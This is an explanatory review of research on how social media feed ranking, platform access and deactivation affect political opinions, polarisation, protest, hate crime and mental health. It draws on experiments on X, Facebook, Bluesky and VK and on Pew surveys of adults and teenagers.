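In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed, called For You, and a chronological one, called Following. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run two experiments at once without X's help. In July 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed each person already used. They then randomly assigned everyone to one feed for about seven weeks and paid them $2.50 to stick to it and complete a second survey.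 Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

This design let the researchers study people who turned the algorithm on separately from people who turned it off. Of those who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 had been using the ranked feed. About half of each group switched to the other feed.

Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into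 Donald Trump unacceptable. They also used X more.

Turning the algorithm off changed none of these opinions. A shortage of data does not explain the result, since this half of the study had three times as many participants as the other. For example, among people who began with the chronological feed, 33% of those who kept it expressed negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 41% of those who switched to the ranked feed. Among people who began with the ranked feed, 41% of those who kept it expressed such views, compared with 40% of those who switched to the chronological feed.

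People's opinions on the news shifted, but affective polarisation (dislike of the other party) and party loyalty did not. The estimated effects on both are precise and close to zero.

### Why turning it off had no effect

Gauthier and colleagues looked for an explanation in the content of the two feeds. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 15% of the chronological feed and 17% of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose from 32% to 33%. The feeds differed more in who had posted, with posts by news organisations falling from 27% to 11% and posts by political activists rising from 22% to 27%.

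The ranked feed also affected whom people followed. At the end, 11.7% of those who had turned the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed with the chronological feed. The researchers also calculated that, at that point, the chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts.

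This could explain why the effects differ. Suppose the algorithm shows someone a post by an activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If she later turns the algorithm off, she stops seeing posts from accounts she doesn't follow, but she still sees his in chronological order. The people who turned the algorithm off in 2023 had typically been using it before the study, so they still followed accounts it had led them to.

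If the same thing happened on Facebook, the 2020 experiments could have missed an effect that ranking had already had, because all three took something away from people who had used a ranked feed for years. Nobody has tested this explanation on Facebook, where users are connected to many friends and relatives they would have added anyway.

The main weakness of the comparison is that people had chosen their initial feed, and the experiment randomised only whether they switched. Users who started on the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to be white, to be college-educated and to use X for serious news. When the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, the difference between turning the algorithm on and turning it off remained. But people who seek out a chronological feed may also differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as wanting more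 control over what they read, and might react more strongly to losing it.

A better test would randomly assign new users to a feed on the day they join. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), points out that the study covers people who already use X often and doesn't show how the algorithm would affect newcomers. Even participants on the chronological feed had probably seen the ranked one before, since it was X's default.

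The conservative direction of the effect may also be specific to X in 2023. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the effect, although the sample was too small to compare them reliably with Democrats. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted on the same page, thinks the algorithm promoted whatever was engaging, which happened to be conservative, and that a similar system could promote other politics elsewhere. This fits the earlier finding that right-leaning accounts lost their advantage on Twitter once researchers adjusted for agitating posts and links to Elon Musk.

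### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between a ranked and a chronological feed changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of post in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a study that Science published in 2025. Experiments on real feeds usually need the platform's cooperation, which researchers rarely get (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, 2025). Piccardi's team instead used a browser extension that intercepted each participant's For You feed on X and rearranged it before it appeared.

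A language model checked every political post for eight warning signs, including dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of the posts participants saw before the feeds changed.

1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the study in the summer of 2024. The extension only monitored their feeds for the first three days. For the next seven days, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

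People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both effects are only just statistically significant (the 95% intervals run from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees and from 0.2 to 4.8). Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly. In answers to short questions inside the feed, anger fell by 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by 5 in the second, with smaller changes in sadness. These changes in mood did not appear in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably brief.

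The first group saw 91% less hostile material than its control group and the second saw 23% more, yet the effects were about the same size. This gives some support to Nyhan's suspicion that adding divisive content has a larger effect than removing it. But the intervals are so wide that one true effect could easily be several times the other.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people used X or how often they liked and shared posts. They also found that political posts received more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts received no more than milder ones. This complicates the simplest theory, that ranking promotes hostility because hostile posts get more reactions. An algorithm that favours political posts in general would still show more hostility, because a third of the political posts in these feeds were hostile.

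The participants used X on a desktop computer, and at least 5% of their feeds had to be political, so the results may not apply to someone who uses X on a phone to follow basketball. The final survey also came only a day after the feeds went back to normal.

### A specially built algorithm on Bluesky

William Brady of Northwestern University, whose earlier research suggested that likes can teach people to express outrage, tested feed ranking with colleagues in a study published in Nature in 2026. They used Bluesky, a network similar to X that lets outsiders build their own feeds, so they knew exactly how each algorithm worked. Nobody outside X or Meta can know this about those companies' systems.

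The researchers recruited 2,000 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and followed them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Each participant got one of three feeds at random:

- a feed ranked by predicted engagement, designed to resemble those of the large platforms
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which ranked the most prolific posters and toxic posts lower and constructive ones higher.

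The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Users of the engagement-based feed thought that people in their network were more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. So ranking can make a community look angrier than it is, because users judge what is normal from the posts they see.

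People with the engagement-based feed did not post, like or share significantly more or less than the others. Brady's earlier experiments had suggested that people also learn outrage from watching others, but eight weeks of a feed with more outrage produced no detectable change in behaviour. Participants in Brady's experiments were trying to collect likes, which gave them a reason to copy what succeeded.

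The diversified feed reduced outrage and toxicity compared with the engagement-based one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers' engagement algorithm was an imitation. The percentages show how much ranking by engagement can amplify outrage, but X or Facebook may amplify it more or less.

### Five rankings over six months

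The longest of these experiments began as a competition. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, invited researchers to propose algorithms that would improve how people treat each other, and had experts judge the entries. The team tested three of the entries and two algorithms of its own in an experiment with 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025, using a browser extension that re-ranked Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. About 2,700 of the participants kept their normal feeds.

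One ranking promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. A second promoted the same kinds of posts and demoted insults, outrage and attacks on groups. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The fourth showed political posts that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would value. It was the closest of the five to bridging-based ranking, which favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. The fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets with a range of political leanings.

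Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's thermometer ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, as participants felt slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues note that American polarisation has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long term, so the effect is equivalent to reversing about two and a half years of that rise.

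All five rankings were estimated to reduce polarisation, but only two of the effects were individually significant. Adding news reduced it by 0.044 standard deviations, and promoting constructive posts while demoting hostile ones reduced it by 0.042. People who received extra news did not score significantly better on questions about the news.

Only three of the ten main outcomes the researchers had specified in advance changed significantly, and well-being, empathy for the other side and support for political violence were not among them. With ten tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce an average of one false positive in every two such studies, and the result for polarisation only just passes that threshold. The polarisation result is more believable because Piccardi's team had already found a similar effect with a similar method.

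The effects on use were tiny. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Outsiders increased the time people spent on X with an algorithm designed for something else, so X's own ranking was presumably not holding their attention as well as possible. At least one company therefore had room to make its feed less divisive without reducing the time people spent on it.

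Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this effect came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The researchers suggest that bad news upsets people, that posts contradicting their expectations can be unpleasant, and that the new material replaced posts they valued. The ranking that demoted hostility did not significantly worsen people's experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five.

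### Comparing the results

| Change to the feed | Time with the new feed | Political effect | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order (Facebook and Instagram, 2020) | Three months | No measurable change in attitudes | Much less time |
| No reshares (Facebook, 2020) | Three months | No measurable change in polarisation; less news knowledge among participants | About 5% less time |
| Fewer like-minded sources (Facebook, 2020; 23,377 people) | Three months | No measurable change in attitudes | No significant change in time |
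| Algorithm on (X, 2023; 1,206 people) | Seven weeks | Opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; polarisation unchanged | More use |
| Algorithm off (X, 2023; 3,759 people) | Seven weeks | No significant change | No significant change |
| Fewer hostile posts (X, 2024; 727 people) | One week | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | No significant change |
| More hostile posts (X, 2024; 529 people) | One week | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party | No significant change |
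| Ranking by engagement instead of time (Bluesky, 2024; 2,000 people across three feeds) | Eight weeks | Others seemed more hostile to the other party | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |
| Five alternative rankings (Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25; 9,386 people) | Up to six months | Polarisation down 0.027 standard deviations | Slightly less on Facebook and Reddit, slightly more on X |

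In the experiments that changed feelings between the parties, researchers selected posts by their content. Nyhan's team demoted posts by source, including holiday photographs from politically like-minded friends, and uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed. Piccardi's team removed nine-tenths of a category of hostile posts that made up about 11% of the feed. If Nyhan's team had cut hostile posts that sharply, they might have seen a change as well.

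The same difference could explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation on X, while Piccardi's team found one a year later. A chronological feed on X also contains plenty of hostility, and Milli and colleagues found in their audit that ranking increased it only moderately. Switching between the chronological and ranked feeds therefore changes a person's exposure to hostility much less than filtering out hostile posts does.

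Platforms differ in how much politics they show. Politics made up about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed in 2020 and about a third of what Piccardi's participants saw on X, although the researchers had recruited people with political feeds. Platform ownership and ranking also changed between studies. Malhotra has said that the Meta results apply to Facebook and Instagram as they were in the autumn of 2020. The X results should likewise be read as applying to X when the data were collected.

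The choice of outcome also matters. Many people have supported the same party for decades, but few had a settled opinion in 2023 about the latest investigation of Donald Trump. It makes sense that seven weeks of different posts would change opinions about the investigation but not party loyalty. The Meta researchers measured attitudes on issues and candidates as well as polarisation, so the choice of outcome explains at most part of their results.

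The length of the experiments does not explain much of the difference in their results. The experiment that changed feeds for the shortest time found one of the larger effects on polarisation, and the one that ran for six months found a small one. Piccardi's team measured the effect within a day, when it may have been at its strongest. Sample size does not explain much either. Nyhan's team calculated that their sample could detect a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 standard deviations, which is smaller than the effect Stray and colleagues found.

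The experiments' results are therefore more consistent than their headlines. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one has not reduced polarisation in any of them, which gives little support to the common proposal to bring chronological feeds back. Showing people fewer hostile posts has reduced polarisation a little.

### Effects that these experiments can't detect

All these experiments altered the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's unchanged, so participants' friends kept seeing and sharing what the normal ranking showed them. Participants with chronological feeds on Facebook therefore still saw posts that the algorithm had helped to spread among their friends. The same problem affected Twitter's chronological control group. These spillovers make the groups being compared more alike, so the effect of ranking usually looks smaller than it is.

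Politicians and publishers had no reason to react either. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020, and about half of Nyhan's participants got the altered feed, or roughly one American user in 20,000. A senator whose post reached a million people would have had about 50 readers with the altered feed, too few for her press office to notice or change its tone for.

If Facebook changed the ranking for everyone, press offices would notice within weeks and could change what they post, like the Polish party that said it had turned more negative after the 2018 change. An experiment on individuals would miss this effect, even if it had made the whole country's politics nastier, because both groups would be reading the same, more negative posts. It would also miss effects that spread through television or conversation, which reach both groups too.

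*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes that depend on one person at a time, but are poorly suited to properties of a whole society, such as how polarised it is. A drug trial works because one patient's pill does not affect the other patients. On social media, a change to one person's feed can affect other people, because posts pass from person to person and the people who write them notice which ones succeed.

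Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because less hostile readers would share less hostile posts and writers would adapt to the new incentives. They may be right, but writers could also learn to phrase attacks in the compassionate language that the software rewards. The experiment left writers' incentives unchanged, so we can't tell from it which would happen.

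Most participants had also used these platforms for years, and a few months of a different feed cannot undo the effects of that use. The X results suggest that some effects of ranking remain after the ranking is removed. Leaving a platform for a few weeks, as people have done in other experiments, removes its current influence but not the effects of past use. To measure what happens when a platform first arrives, researchers need to compare whole communities that got it at different times.

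## Natural experiments and deactivation studies

Natural experiments use events outside researchers' control to estimate cause and effect. For example, when a platform reaches some towns or colleges before others, researchers can compare places that have it with places that don't yet. In deactivation studies, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for a few weeks. Both methods measure the effect of having the platform at all, so they can detect benefits, such as making it easier to organise a protest, as well as harms.

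### The chance early spread of VK

Cities with many social media users also tend to be larger, younger and richer, and their residents might protest more anyway. To separate a platform's effect from these differences, researchers need a case in which some cities gained more users by chance. Economists found one in the early history of VKontakte (VK), a Russian network similar to Facebook.

Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, the year he graduated from St Petersburg State University. He invited students through a university forum and approved each account himself. The students' friends and relatives back home were more likely to join early, and their friends followed. Cities that had sent many students to the university in Durov's time therefore tended to have more VK users five years later.

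Suppose two similar cities each sent 60 students to the university over 15 years, but the first sent 30 of them while Durov was there and the second sent only 10. The difference probably has nothing to do with politics, but it leads people in the first city to take up VK earlier. If cities like the first later have more protests than cities like the second, VK is a likely reason. Economists call a source of chance variation like this an instrument. The researchers also held constant the number of students each city had sent a few years earlier and later, in case some cities had closer ties to the university.

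### Protests against electoral fraud

In December 2011, reports and videos of fraud in a parliamentary election set off Russia's largest protests since the end of the Soviet Union. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, compared 625 cities, leaving out Moscow and St Petersburg. They estimated that a 10% increase in VK users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%.

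They also checked whether these cities had always been more rebellious. VK use in 2011 did not predict which cities had protested in 2005, between 1997 and 2002, or in the last years of the Soviet Union. It also did not predict how they had voted before VK existed.

VK seems to have increased protest by helping people who were already angry to act together, rather than by telling them about the fraud, which state television ignored. Support for the government was, if anything, higher in cities with more VK users, and political posts on VK were on average neutral or favourable to the government. The effect on protest was stronger in large cities, where it is harder to organise a crowd. Protests were also smaller where users were divided between VK and Facebook. People discussed the fraud on both networks, so the division should not have kept anyone from hearing about it, but it made it harder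 to arrange a time and place. These findings fit Clay Shirky's argument about cheap tools for collective action better than the hope that uncensored information would turn people against authoritarian rulers.

This is some of the best evidence that the companies partly kept their promise. But Zuckerberg had also predicted that governments would respond to these new voices, and Russia's government prosecuted activists. It charged more than 30 of them after a Moscow rally in May 2012 ended in clashes with the police, and the movement declined without achieving much. Durov had refused a request from the security service to block opposition groups, but he lost control of VK in 2014. In *Social media and protest participation* (2023), a summary of their work, Enikolopov and his co-authors note that the protests surprised the government and warn that a prepared government can censor or manipulate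 what people see. Morozov had made much the same argument in 2011.

### An error in the map

In 2023 the three economists published a correction, *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"*. A coding mistake had given 58 of the 625 cities the wrong coordinates, and therefore the wrong distances from Moscow and St Petersburg, which the analysis controlled for. The method only works if the number of Durov's fellow students from a city predicts the city's VK use. With the correct distances, the estimate of that link fell from 0.13 to 0.03, and the link was no longer clear.

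The economists attribute the link's disappearance to the two corrected distances being almost perfectly correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. They prefer to use driving distances instead, since students probably travelled by road. The link then returns, and a 10% increase in VK users raises the probability of a protest by about 4.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 11.6.

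Driving distance is a sensible choice, but the technical explanation is only partly convincing. Controls that overlap this much usually produce imprecise estimates, and here both estimates were precise. That suggests cities closer to St Petersburg than to Moscow really did use VK more, for reasons that may have little to do with Durov's fellow students. The rest of the evidence is stronger. Even with the corrected straight-line distances, cities that had sent more students in Durov's years had more protests, though it is less certain that VK was the reason.

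### Hate crime in the same country

Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, applied the same method to ethnic hate crimes, using records that SOVA, a Russian non-profit, kept from 2007 to 2015. They measured how nationalist each city already was by its 2003 vote for Rodina, an openly xenophobic party. A 10% increase in VK users raised hate crimes by 21.7% where Rodina had done best, but had no effect where the party had hardly any support. The results were stronger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VK helped people find accomplices.

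The researchers also tested whether VK had changed people's attitudes. Because few people admit to a stranger that they dislike other ethnic groups, in 2018 the researchers gave more than 4,000 people a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. A random group got a longer list that included the sentence "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." If people agree with an average of 2.0 statements on the short list and 2.4 on the long one, about 40% agree with the extra sentence, but nobody can tell which people those are. By this measure, a 10% increase in VK users raised the share of people with hostile views by 9.5%. When the researchers asked directly, as an ordinary opinion poll would, they found no clear effect. So VK appears to have made people more hostile without making them more willing to admit it.

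The two Russian studies cover the same network, VK, in overlapping years. People who want to protest against a stolen election and people who want to attack migrants both need to find others nearby who want to do the same. VK helped with both, and its effect depended on what people in a city already wanted. A platform could hardly have offered the benefit without the danger just by making it easier or harder for people to connect. It would have had to treat groups differently according to their aims. Both studies also rely on the home towns of the same students, so a flaw in the method would weaken both.

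### Attacks on refugees in Germany

The Russian studies compare cities over several years. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz looked for a faster effect in Germany, where more than a million refugees and migrants arrived in 2015 and 2016. According to *Did Facebook fuel Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany?* (2018), a summary by the German crime-prevention organisation Deutscher Präventionstag, they examined 3,335 attacks over two years.

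In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Müller and Schwarz report that when anti-refugee feeling on Facebook rose, attacks on refugees increased more in municipalities with high social media use than in otherwise similar ones. News could explain part of this pattern, because a crime by a refugee might prompt both angry posts and revenge attacks. They therefore looked at internet and Facebook outages, and found that attacks followed the mood on Facebook less closely during them, as would be expected if Facebook was helping to turn anger into violence. In a 2019 draft, they wrote that outages "fully undo" the correlation, but this claim is not in the abstract of the published version.

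Critics had several objections. Facebook does not publish its number of users in each German town, so Müller and Schwarz estimated general use partly from the followers of the German page for Nutella, the chocolate spread. This is a rough measure, although people who like Nutella are distributed fairly evenly across the country. Major outages are also rare, so the most persuasive evidence comes from a small number of weeks.

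Bursztyn and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that hateful posts might change when attacks happen but not how many happen. Suppose a town would have had six attacks in two months, three in each. If a burst of hateful posts in the second month leads one group to delay its first-month attack and join the anger, the town has two attacks in the first month and four in the second. Attacks rise in the month of the posts, but the total is still six.

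A later study makes this explanation less likely. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) requires large platforms to remove illegal posts quickly. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that the law reduced anti-refugee crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users. If posts affected only the timing of attacks, removing them should not have produced a lasting fall. Two of the three researchers also wrote the original study, so this is not independent confirmation.

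### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when anyone could join. Students needed an email address from an approved college, so those at each college gained access at a definite time. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges averaged 86 Facebook users per 100 undergraduates.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 answers to a national survey of students' health. They compared changes at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges whose access hadn't changed. Suppose the share of students reporting depression rises from 25% to 29% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 22% to 24% at one that is still waiting. They would attribute the extra 2-point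 rise at the first college to Facebook. The 3-point gap that existed beforehand wouldn't affect the estimate.

Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, or to about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The effect was larger among students who were more likely to become ill, and it seemed to grow with time on the platform. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had harmed their academic work.

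Braghieri and his co-authors think that Facebook made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with others. The effect was especially strong for those living off campus, who were more likely to miss parties and then see posts about them. Students at colleges with Facebook also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs, which fits what people were posting at the time.

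The method assumes that mental health at the different colleges would have followed parallel trends without Facebook. Dean Eckles, who has worked for both Facebook and Twitter, doubts this in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). Facebook went first to elite universities and reached many community colleges last. Students in the earliest group already had worse mental health than those in the last group, by about as much as the estimated effect of Facebook. With a starting gap that large, it is hard to be sure that the two groups would have changed in step.

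Much of the evidence depends on comparing these two groups. Without the earliest colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.14, which includes both zero and the original 0.085. The smaller sample therefore neither confirms nor refutes the finding. The authors replied that leaving out the earliest colleges could make the effect look too small, because students there had used Facebook longest and may have been more vulnerable. Eckles answered that greater vulnerability is another reason to doubt the parallel trends.

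A separate analysis in the paper avoids some of this difficulty by comparing students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. Together, the results make harm plausible, but the 0.085 estimate is uncertain and applies to college students using a website with profiles and lists of friends. Braghieri and colleagues caution that their estimates can't be used to judge the effects of features Facebook added later, or whether people learn to cope after many years of use.

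### Paying people to leave

Random assignment removes the need to assume parallel trends. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Braghieri and two other economists recruited Americans who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and paid a random group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, and spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone.

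People paid to deactivate Facebook knew less about the news, by 0.19 standard deviations, and their views on political issues became less polarised. A combined measure of polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations, but affective polarisation did not clearly change. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. After the payments ended, many still used Facebook less.

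Two years later Meta and outside academics ran a much larger version as part of the 2020 election project. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. One group deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the election, while a control group did so for only the first of those weeks. The six-week group took less part in politics than the control group, mainly because they did less online, and were about as likely to vote. Leaving either platform had close to no effect on affective polarisation, views on issues, opinions of the candidates or belief that the election was legitimate.

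The main measure of political knowledge did not change significantly either. On its separate parts, people who had left Facebook seemed to know less about general news and may also have believed less misinformation. This trade-off is plausible because news and misinformation reach people through the same feed, but it comes from secondary analyses and needs more support. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced support for Donald Trump, but the evidence did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

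In a 2025 paper from the same project, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and their co-authors report on happiness, depression and anxiety. Deactivating Facebook improved users' emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041. Across the studies, leaving Facebook has made people feel slightly better, but by much less than the public argument about social media would suggest.

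The 2018 and 2020 results on polarisation differ only on policy views, which moved closer together in 2018 and hardly moved in 2020. The 2020 sample was far larger, but many people may have made up their minds by that autumn, and the control group had also given up Facebook for a week.

### Bosnia and Cyprus

American users who leave Facebook can easily find people who disagree with them at work or in the family. That is harder in a country where ethnic groups live apart. Nejla Asimovic and colleagues asked Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to deactivate their accounts for a week in July 2019 that included the anniversary of the 1995 Srebrenica genocide, in which Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. The researchers expected that avoiding Facebook at such a time would improve users' attitudes to other ethnic groups.

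Compared with staying on Facebook, leaving it worsened people's opinions of other ethnic groups, mainly among those whose surroundings were ethnically uniform. For them, Facebook may be one of the few places to meet members of other groups, and a week of conversation within their own group may be more hostile than a week online. As in the United States, people who left knew less about the news and seemed to feel somewhat better.

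When the team repeated the experiment in Cyprus, where Greek and Turkish Cypriots mostly live on opposite sides of a dividing line, they found no clear overall effect on attitudes toward the other group. The Bosnian result therefore doesn't generalize to all divided societies. But the team did not find in either experiment that leaving Facebook improved relations between groups. Zuckerberg's 2012 prediction that people would meet a wider range of perspectives may hold best where they have the fewest other ways to do so.

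### The wider pattern

In 2023 Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues published a systematic review of 496 studies from around the world on digital media and democracy. Most of the studies linked greater use with more political participation and more exposure to political information. They also linked it with less trust in institutions, more polarisation and more support for populist parties. The benefits appeared most often in authoritarian states and new democracies, and the harms were more pronounced in established democracies.

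One might expect this pattern if digital media help outsiders of every kind. In countries where the state controls television, the outsiders include people protesting against fraud. If the press is already free, ordinary critics gain less from access to an audience, and people whom editors had kept out gain more, including some whom editors had good reason to exclude. Falling trust is also ambiguous, since people who learn that officials are stealing ought to trust them less.

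Only a small minority of the studies in the review could establish cause and effect, so most of the evidence for the pattern is correlational. Distrust of government may lead people to use social media. But some of the causal work is consistent with the pattern. Fergusson and Molina, cited by Braghieri and colleagues, found that Facebook's expansion increased protest in many countries. Guriev and others, cited by Bursztyn and colleagues, found that the spread of 3G mobile internet reduced support for governments and increased votes for populists. VK, by contrast, seems to have raised support for the Russian government while helping its opponents to organise, so an average across countries may not describe any one of them.

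### Why these studies can't isolate ranking

When people join or leave a platform, they gain or lose access, sharing tools and often a ranked feed together, so studies of these changes measure the combined effect. Suppose access to Facebook raises someone's score on a news quiz by 3 points because friends post links, but its ranking lowers the score by 1 point by promoting other material. A deactivation study would find that people who leave lose 2 points. It would find the same if access added 2 points and ranking had no effect. If the two effects were equal and opposite, the study would find no change, although changing the ranking could still raise scores.

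Ranking cannot explain some of these results, because the platforms did not yet use it. VK did not introduce an algorithmic feed until 2016, after the protests and the last hate crimes in the Russian data. Facebook had no feed at all during the college launches that Braghieri and colleagues rely on most. If those estimates are right, a platform can bring people onto the streets, help violent racists find each other and make students unhappy without ranking what they see. Facebook did rank its feed during the attacks in Germany, but an outage cuts off messages and groups along with the feed, so the German results cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

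Leaving a platform also differs from never having had it. Braghieri and colleagues point out that a paid volunteer leaves while everyone else stays. A student who closes her account misses the party if her friends send the invitations on Facebook, whereas before 2004 they would have had to invite her some other way. Deactivation studies may therefore miss harms and benefits that depend on a whole community using the platform. Volunteers also know what the researchers are studying, and the payment may cheer them up. The 2018 experiment's main sample included only people willing to leave for a month for $102 or less, which would have excluded those who value Facebook most.

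Neither the 2020 deactivation experiment nor the tests of feed settings during the same election found a measurable change in affective polarisation. If deactivating Facebook made almost no difference to users' polarisation, its ranking could have had a large short-term effect on them only if something else on the platform had cancelled it out. To measure the effect of ranking on whole communities, a company could introduce a ranked feed in some cities a year before others and let outside researchers compare them.

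## Surveys of users and the dispute over young people

Participants in deactivation studies are people willing to leave a platform for money, and most have been adults. Researchers can use opinion surveys to reach teenagers as well, and to ask about benefits that an index of depression would miss. But respondents report what they believe social media does to them, and they can be wrong.

### What adults think

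In 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed people in 37 countries about social media and democracy. *Americans Are Negative About Social Media's Impact on Democracy* (Fagan, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults said social media was harming their democracy, the same share as in 2022. The United States was an outlier in the 2022 survey. Across the 19 countries in that survey, a median of 57% called social media good for democracy and 35% called it bad, according to The Living Library. Other countries have since moved towards the American view, with the negative share rising in 16 of the 26 countries where Pew had older figures, according to AsiaOne's *Social media harms democracy by spreading rumours, survey shows* (2026).

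People in richer countries are more likely to see social media as harmful than people in Ghana, Kenya or Nigeria. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Majorities in Most Countries Surveyed Say Social Media Is Good for Democracy* reports that 77% of Nigerians and Mexicans thought social media had been good for their democracy, based on surveys from 2022 and 2023. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review, with more of the benefits in newer democracies.

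Most people in the 2026 survey thought social media manipulates and divides people, but most also said that it informs them and gives them a voice in politics, as Fagan (2026) reports in *Across the Globe, People Increasingly Say Social Media Is Harming Democracy*. This suggests that much of the public thinks the companies kept their promise and that keeping it did harm. But respondents can't compare their country with what it would be like without social media, and news about scandals and lawsuits may have influenced their answers. The survey is therefore only weak evidence that democracy has suffered, though it is good evidence that trust has fallen.

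People are better placed to report what has happened in their own lives. About a quarter of Americans have friends they met online, and most of them have met those friends in person, according to McClain (2026), in *Younger and LGBTQ Adults in the U.S. Stand Out for Finding Friendship*.

### What teenagers say

Pew Research Center's *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. About seven in ten users of each platform called their experience mostly positive, and 3% called it mostly negative. On TikTok, 15% said that what they saw made them feel better about themselves, 3% said it made them feel worse, and most reported no difference. Snapchat had the largest share of users who said it helped their friendships, at 44%.

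The answers about sleep were much less positive, with roughly four in ten TikTok users saying the app cut into it. About three in ten Snapchat users had experienced name-calling, rumours or threats on the app. Parents were also more worried than their children. Among teenage TikTok users, 28% thought they spent too much time on the app, while 44% of parents thought their teenagers did.

Pew's previous survey, in 2024, covered social media as a whole. Faverio, Anderson and Park (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health*, report that 48% of teenagers thought it had a mostly negative effect on people their age, up from 32% in 2022. Only 14% thought it had a mostly negative effect on themselves, up from 9%. Girls were more likely than boys to say it hurt their mental health (25% against 14%), but also more likely to say it made them feel they had people who would support them (57% against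 45%). Among all teenagers, 74% said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel supported, down from 67% two years earlier.

A teenager could reasonably worry about people her age while being fine herself, which may explain part of the gap between 48% and 14%. If social media harms 14% of teenagers, someone with ten randomly chosen friends has a 78% chance of knowing at least one teenager it harms. Some teenagers probably also exaggerate the danger to others.

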